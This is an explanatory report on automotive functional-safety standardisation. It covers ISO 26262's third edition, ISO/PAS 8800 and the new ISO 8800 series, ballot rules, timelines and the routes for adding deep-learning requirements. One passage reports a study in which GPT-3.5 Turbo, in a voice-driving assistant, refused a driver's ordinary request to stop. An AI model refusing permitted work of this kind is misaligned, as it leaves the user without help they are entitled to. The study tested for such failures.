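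Keeping a network at QM beside a conventional monitor reduces the work under ISO 26262, but the network may still need a SOTIF analysis and, in the view of Abbaspour and colleagues, the full process of the PAS. The QM rating in their example also depended on an exposure of E2, and an exposure of E3 would have raised it to ASIL A.

They derived nine requirements for the software, including these:

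- It must combine at least three kinds of sensor data, from satellite positioning, camera and radar.
- Its accuracy may fall by less than 1 per cent when the position is off by 5 metres or the weather is moderately bad.
- It must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

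The requirements are far more specific than anything in the PAS, which shows that a team can turn the PAS's general steps into testable statements. But the numbers are hard to reconcile. Another requirement has the software calculate its confidence five times a second. If it also classifies the road at that rate, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one.

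Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres, so meeting the target would require that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications cause such an event. They propose to measure the resulting risk and tighten the requirements until it is low enough. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measurements, so it shows how to write requirements under the PAS but does not establish that a system built to them is safe.

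Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) found in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that the PAS fits large language models (LLMs) less well. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses an LLM to turn a driver's spoken requests into commands for the car. They gave each of four models 30 spoken requests. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, refused to help. It was also the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

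The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. The keyword program itself responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes, so the match rate does not measure accuracy. Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

Their criticism of the PAS does not depend on those models. ISO defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do, but the PAS devotes only a few short sections to it. The suggested measures include training the model with a suitable reward, but a carmaker usually can't do this with a model it buys from an AI company, and it doesn't control which data the company used. A pedestrian detector built on a purchased foundation model can have the same problem. If the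 supplier can't say which images the foundation model was trained on, the carmaker can't show that its test images were not among them.

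## The third edition of ISO 26262 and the ISO 8800 series, 2023 to December 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to neural networks without changing its text, which has stayed the same since 2018. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* points out that neither that text nor the current SOTIF standard mentions DNNs by name. The third edition of ISO 26262 could change this, and national standards bodies are voting on its draft until early January 2027. Meanwhile, ISO has started turning the PAS into a full standard, ISO 8800. Rules for deep learning could now go into either standard, so people who would rather keep them out of ISO 26262 have a good reason to suggest ISO 8800 instead.

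### How a company gets a sentence into ISO 26262

ISO's members, which vote on its standards, are national standards bodies such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. Each has one vote, however many car companies its country has, and carmakers themselves have no vote. The national bodies nominate experts, who write the drafts in working groups. WG 8 writes ISO 26262 and WG 14 writes the documents on AI safety. Both groups belong to subcommittee SC 32, so the same countries vote on both groups' documents.

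| Stage | What happens | Third edition of ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The subcommittee's members agree to start the project | Projects registered on 21 October 2024 |
| Working draft | Experts in WG 8 write the text and comment on it | Comments on second drafts closed on 3 March 2026 |
| Committee draft (optional) | The subcommittee's members comment | No public date |
| Draft International Standard (DIS) | National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks | Ballots opened on 14 October 2026 |
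| Final draft (FDIS) | National bodies vote yes or no | Still to come |
| Publication | The new edition replaces the old one | Second quarter of 2028, by the most recent forecast |

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which govern this process, a DIS is approved if at least two thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. If 24 countries cast votes that count, seven negative votes are enough to block approval. ISO (2026), in its August *ISO Update*, summarises the rule as approval by at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote, and applies the same threshold to the final draft.

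Suppose a German supplier wants Part 6 to require a specification of the training data, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018. Its engineers would choose the clause to change, write the exact new wording with a reason, and take it to the DIN group that follows Part 6. If the group agrees, DIN submits the proposal as a comment with its vote. WG 8 has to answer every comment but may reject any. A comment carries more weight if DIN also votes no, because WG 8 then has a reason to negotiate. After the DIS, the supplier has little chance of getting the change, because national bodies can only accept or reject the final draft.

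Adding text to the standard is easier earlier, while WG 8 is still writing it. To take part at that stage, the supplier would ask DIN to nominate one of the supplier's engineers to the working group. Ten German suppliers could send better arguments than one, but they would still have only Germany's vote, so companies that want a common concept in the standard need allies in several countries.

Companies have earlier deadlines than countries. BSI accepts British comments on draft Parts 3 and 12 until 7 December 2026, about a month before the ISO ballot ends, which gives BSI time to decide what to send.

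### The timetable

ISO registered the revisions of Part 6 and other parts on 21 October 2024. Sixteen days later, it confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 (ISO, 2018), so that edition stays in force until the new one replaces it.

The parts have since progressed more or less together. Comments on the second working drafts of Parts 1, 4, 9 and 11 closed on 3 March 2026. The 12-week ballots on Parts 5, 8 and 10 opened on 14 October. BSI opened public comment on Parts 7, 8 and 9 the same day, according to its *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. Part 2 and Part 6, the software part, also have DIS numbers. No public ballot date is available for Part 6, but if its ballot opened with the others, voting ends on 6 January 2027.

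Forecasts of the third edition's publication date have slipped. In January, Ward (2024) expected it in the last quarter of 2027, "subject to change" (*Developments in ISO 26262*). The most recent forecast, from July 2026, is the second quarter of 2028. It comes from *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Omnex. This forecast deserves some caution because Omnex expected the DIS in the last quarter of 2027, a year later than it came out, and allowed only about six months between the DIS and publication.

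The second edition took much longer than six months. *Heads Up*, a notice on an Institution of Engineering and Technology online forum, announced that the edition's DIS ballot would run from 21 September to early December. The catalogue entry for ISO (2011) dates the draft of Part 6 to September 2016, and ISO published the finished edition on 17 December 2018, almost 27 months after the ballot opened. If the third edition takes as long from 14 October 2026, it will be published in January 2029. Publication in the second quarter of 2028 is possible if WG 8 works faster this time, but nothing in the public record shows that it will.

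The old timetable is also why the second edition contains nothing from the first assessments of neural networks. Salay and colleagues made their recommendations in 2017, after the ballot had closed. The third edition is the first that their work could have influenced from the start.

### What the draft contains about AI

UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, posted on 2 January 2024, predicted that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an "Annex C for configuration of machine learning" and include guidelines for training data. Preparatory work had begun only a few months earlier, and the post appeared long before a draft was available.

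The mention of Annex C is puzzling. BSI's *BS ISO 26262-6* lists the contents of the second edition's draft, in which Annex C covers software configuration and has no special connection to machine learning. There is some logic in extending it, because a network's weights, like the calibration values in an engine controller, are numbers that change what a fixed program does. But an engineer can usually say what a calibration value is for and give a sensible range for it. With hundreds of millions of weights, a range check on each one would show whether the file was damaged, but almost nothing about whether the network can find pedestrians.

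ISO's public abstract of draft Part 6 does not support the forecast. It lists software safety requirements, architecture, unit design, verification, integration and testing, plus configurable software, but does not mention machine learning, neural networks or training data. Like the 2018 edition, the draft excludes nominal performance, so a network that works as built but misses a pedestrian would still fall under SOTIF.

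This evidence is limited because the abstract covers only the scope and might not mention a new annex or a few new table rows. ISO may also have copied the abstracts from the previous edition without updating them, in which case they wouldn't reflect what WG 8 has added since. The abstract for draft Part 5 still refers to the 2018 versions of Parts 10 and 11 for further guidance, although the draft of a new Part 10 is out for ballot at the same time.

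In a July 2026 post, Omnex put the validation of machine learning, including training data and "neural net drift", first on a list of gaps for the ISO 26262 committees to address. This suggests that the working drafts probably had not dealt with the subject thoroughly. Omnex also reported about 300 comments on Part 6, more than on any other part, but did not describe their content. Its information was slightly out of date, however. Four months after the comment period on the second draft had ended, the post still described comments on the first as due.

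Ward is closer to the work, as head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA. In slides from January 2024, he asked how to "integrate" ISO/PAS 8926, the specification on complex existing software, into the next edition of ISO 26262, but how to keep ISO/PAS 8800 and the specification on automated driving aligned with ISO 26262. He also noted that AI was moving very fast and that committees were writing many standards for it. This suggests that at least one leading participant expected at the outset that AI would stay in its own document.

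It remains unknown whether draft Part 6 contains any text on machine learning, because no WG 8 member has publicly said and forecasts from 2024 can't establish it. Based on the available evidence, the draft is unlikely to contain a full set of requirements for DNNs, but it may include a reference or some limited guidance.

Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis and the functional safety concept, used to be called "Concept phase". ISO's catalogue now lists it as "Product development at the item level". Ward's slides may help explain the change. He pointed out that the standard grew up around separate systems such as brakes and steering, while newer cars run many functions on a few central computers, and asked what the "item" is in such a car. The same question comes up when one network supplies detections to emergency braking, cruise control and parking. The new title doesn't show whether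 or how WG 8 has answered it.

### From ISO/PAS 8800 to a series

WG 14 first looked set to continue with a specification. ISO had a proposal on its books for a PAS 8800-2, "General requirements", whose scope closely followed that of the 2024 document. On 3 March 2026, ISO (2026) received a proposal for ISO 8800-1 as a full International Standard. Thirteen days later, ISO recorded the PAS proposal as abandoned. On 7 October, a week before the ISO 26262 ballots opened, it registered two full standards:

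- ISO 8800-1, on definitions and concepts
- ISO 8800-2, on general requirements

Because a full standard does not expire as a PAS does, regulators and carmakers can cite it over a long period.

The first two parts of ISO 8800 will be more general than the document they replace, ISO/PAS 8800, which focuses on machine learning. ISO 8800-2 is meant to contain the AI safety life cycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology and any application. Later parts can then refine these requirements for particular methods, "such as machine learning", and add examples. A supplier looking for specific requirements on training a pedestrian detector will have to wait for a later part, and ISO has not yet registered one.

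The new series also describes the risk more briefly. The PAS covers undesired behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, while the new series covers undesired behaviour "due to AI errors". Part 1 will have to define that term carefully. If the definition includes memory faults that corrupt a network's weights, the series overlaps with the hardware part of ISO 26262. If it excludes them, engineers must find the cause of a wrong output before they know which standard applies.

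The ISO 8800 series is probably several years away. ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months from registration to publication, and the third edition of ISO 26262 will have taken about 43 months if it appears in May 2028. Counting the same intervals from October 2026 would put publication of the series between January and May 2030, less than a year before the PAS expires in December 2030.

Two Technical Reports may arrive sooner. WG 14 began work on both on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) concerns ISO/TR 25016, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) concerns ISO/TR 25026. Neither report can set requirements, but both could be useful because engineers tend to copy worked examples. If ISO/TR 25016 included a worked example covering every step for pedestrian braking, suppliers would have something close to a reference concept,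 even if each company still had to choose its own miss rate.

In January 2025, weeks after ISO/PAS 8800 came out, the British standards body BSI published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the specification to an example. Hawkins, of the University of York, also led the work on AMLAS and sits on the British committee that follows SC 32. National work of this kind can give WG 14 a tested example to start from.

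### A proposed numerical target

China wants the next standard on AI in cars to contain numbers. In September 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported that Chinese and American experts would jointly lead an international standard on AI safety in cars, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. China has not led an international project in this field before. The article gives no ISO number. ISO/TR 25026 on methods and metrics has the most similar title, but the article describes concrete requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and data sets, which a Technical Report could not impose.

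According to 王, the existing documents offer only general principles. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the new standard should turn such principles into measurable benchmarks and practical safeguards. Li named one indicator, a failure rate of no more than one incident in 10,000 hours of automated driving. Engineers would divide this rate among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes this step, and no other standard provides it.

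A target of this size is feasible to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it, a company needs about 30,000 hours of driving without an incident, which 100 cars driving nonstop would complete in less than two weeks. Dividing the target lengthens the test. For example, if perception is allowed to cause only a third of the incidents, its limit is one incident in 30,000 hours, and the test grows to 90,000 hours.

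Whether the target is strict enough depends on what counts as an incident, which the article doesn't define. A million cars that each drive themselves for 300 hours a year would be allowed 30,000 incidents a year. That would be a good result if the cars only stopped for no reason on quiet streets, but a terrible one if they hit people. Companies that have avoided shared numbers for years would probably argue more over the definition than over the figure.

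### How WG 8 and WG 14 divide the work

| | WG 8 | WG 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Functional safety | Safety and artificial intelligence |
| Current work | Third edition of ISO 26262 | ISO 8800 series, ISO/TR 25016, ISO/TR 25026 |
| Risk it covers | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Undesired vehicle behaviour due to AI errors |
| German counterpart | Separate groups for basic requirements and for software | A group for AI in cars |
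| British counterpart | Committee AUE/32/1 | Committee AUE/32/1 |

Within a product, Skoglund and colleagues draw a boundary around the trained model and the AI system that contains it. The division of work between committees is less clear. A supplier that wants a training-data clause in Part 6 has to convince DIN's software group, while the people who know most about training data meet in another group and have their own standard to write. In Britain, one committee comments on both standards and also follows the groups on cybersecurity, software updates and automated driving. This makes contradictions easier to notice, but the same volunteers have to keep up with five groups.

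A proposal can go unadopted even if neither group opposes it. WG 8 can reply that machine learning belongs to WG 14, which can add requirements for AI elements but can't change a table in Part 6. WG 14 can only write that developers of neural networks should read the table differently, as it did in the PAS.

### The routes compared

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but text in it can carry more force than text in ISO 8800. China is the clearest case. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) describes three new mandatory national standards, for automatic emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving. All three refer to GB/T 34590, China's version of ISO 26262, and their annexes require a review of the functional safety documents. These documents used to be recommended practice, but a vehicle now needs them for approval, just as it needs track and road tests.

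The first of these standards covers the function used as an example throughout. If ISO 26262 contained a rule about the training images for a braking network, and China carried the rule over into GB/T 34590, inspectors there could ask for the evidence. A rule in ISO 8800 would need a separate reference. However, the article is about chips and does not discuss neural networks. It relies on a chip-testing firm and a chip maker, which both benefit when customers take the documents seriously.

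Here are the ways in which rules for deep learning could still reach ISO 26262. The likelihoods are judgements from the evidence above.

| Route | Deadline | Force | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirements through comments on draft Part 6 | About 6 January 2027, earlier in each country | Required for conformity | Low |
| A note that points to ISO/PAS 8800 | Same | None | High |
| A requirement to follow ISO 8800 | Same for the third edition | Required for conformity | Very low before 2030 |
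| A new annex in Part 6 | Same | Depends on whether ISO makes it normative | Low, unless the draft already has one |
| Guidance in Part 10 | Same | None | Moderate |
| An amendment to the third edition | None, but hardly before 2029 | Required for conformity | Low to moderate |
| A fourth edition | Probably the early 2030s | Required for conformity | Moderate |

**Comments on the DIS** work well for small changes, such as a definition or an extra row in a table, but are poorly suited to a complete set of requirements for DNNs. Salay and Czarnecki's proposal had twelve new requirements, and most countries would see such text for the first time after they had voted. WG 8 would probably need a second ballot, which would delay all the companies waiting for changes unrelated to AI.

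WG 8 could name ISO/PAS 8800 by adding one sentence to the scope of the draft parts, where a note already says that other dedicated safety standards can complement ISO 26262 "or vice versa". This would take almost no work, and it would help an engineer who opens Part 6 and finds no guidance on neural networks. Making the reference compulsory is much harder, because the PAS is due for replacement and ISO registered its successor only in October 2026, so there is hardly a text to cite.

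ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, which limits what an annex or guidance on deep learning could cover. An annex to Part 6 could cover mistakes in labelling or in the training software, which are systematic faults, but not how many pedestrians a network is allowed to miss. Part 10 is easier to change because it is purely informative, but for the same reason it can't settle a disagreement with an assessor. ISO states that if Part 10 is inconsistent with another part, the other part applies. Part 11 on semiconductors, the precedent for a part about one technology, is also informative, and ISO describes its content as possible interpretations that don't rule out others.

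ISO can amend a standard between editions. BSI's list shows that SC 32's 2023 standard on software updates was amended in 2024. A similar amendment to Part 6 could follow the third edition by a year or two. It would need its own ballot, and WG 8 would have to want it so soon after finishing four years of work on all the parts.

Material can also enter ISO 26262 more slowly, by first appearing in a PAS. ISO/PAS 8926 covers the reuse of existing software. When BSI invited comments on the proposal, it explained that the methods in ISO 26262 suited newly developed software, small and simple components, or software with plenty of experience in the field, and that large existing programs fitted none of these categories. Committee members wrote a separate document for such programs, published in early 2024, and Ward expected WG 8 to bring it into the next edition. A pretrained network that a carmaker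 buys from an AI company is in much the same position as those programs. But ISO/PAS 8926 covers ordinary software, which ISO 26262 was written for, so adding it to the standard does not raise the problem of nominal performance.

Whatever WG 8 adds will also take time to reach cars on the road, because the draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out. A carmaker that starts work on a braking system in 2027 could follow the 2018 edition and sell cars with that system well into the 2030s.

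### Estimating the fourth edition

ISO published the first edition of Part 6 on 14 November 2011 and the second on 17 December 2018, 85 months later. If the third edition appears in May 2028, the next interval will be 113 months. The average of the two gives:

(85 + 113) / 2 = 99 months

May 2028 + 99 months = August 2036

The result depends on when the third edition comes out and on which interval repeats itself:

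| Third edition | Fourth, after 85 months | Fourth, after the average interval | Fourth, after the longer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027, Ward's forecast | December 2034 | November 2035 | October 2036 |
| May 2028, Omnex's forecast | June 2035 | August 2036 | October 2037 |
| January 2029, at the second edition's pace | February 2036 | August 2037 | February 2039 |

This forecast is based on only two intervals, and a serious accident or a new regulation could bring the fourth edition sooner. Still, it would have to arrive many years earlier than estimated to be a good place for rules about the networks that companies are training now. The middle date in the table is 19 years after Salay and colleagues published their recommendations.

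### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard comes from the engineers who have to apply it. Suppose a programmer changes how the software resizes camera images, so that pixel values round differently. The resizing program is ordinary software and passes its tests under ISO 26262. The network, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800, has not changed, but it now misses more pedestrians at dusk because the images no longer look quite like those it learned from. Each team followed its own standard, and the hazard came from how the two programs work together. A good safety manager would catch this with one standard or two, but a single standard would make it harder to overlook.

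Abbaspour and colleagues argue for evaluating functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety together. Their motorway example supports this, since it needed no ASIL but still left a hazard to address. A company can carry out that joint evaluation using three separate documents, without ISO merging them.

A merger would change the scope of ISO 26262. Many of the draft parts, from the vocabulary to the guidelines, include a scope sentence that excludes nominal performance. Deleting it would extend the standard far beyond neural networks, to questions such as how well ordinary brakes and headlights must perform, which the car industry has always handled elsewhere. WG 8 could make an exception for AI, but the standard would then cover a neural network that overlooked a pedestrian and not a conventional radar program that made the same mistake.

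Separate documents can also be updated faster. Twenty-two months after publishing the PAS, ISO registered its successor, and it can add a part to the series whenever a new method needs one. Most of the electronics in a car contain no neural network, so people who develop window lifters and airbag controllers gain nothing from waiting for experts to agree on training data. ISO moved SOTIF out of ISO 26262 partly because it was delaying work on the rest of the standard.

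Because separate groups write the standards on different schedules, the documents never quite match. If the forecasts hold, the third edition of ISO 26262 will come out in 2028 and ISO 8800 around 2030. Omnex expects the draft of a revised SOTIF standard in the last quarter of 2028, and BSI lists February 2027 as the start of drafting for the next specification on automated driving. Each group will therefore have to work from versions of the others' documents that are about to change. Because its standard will come after the new ISO 26262, WG 14 can at least explain to developers of neural networks how to apply each clause of that edition, whatever WG 8 has decided to leave out.
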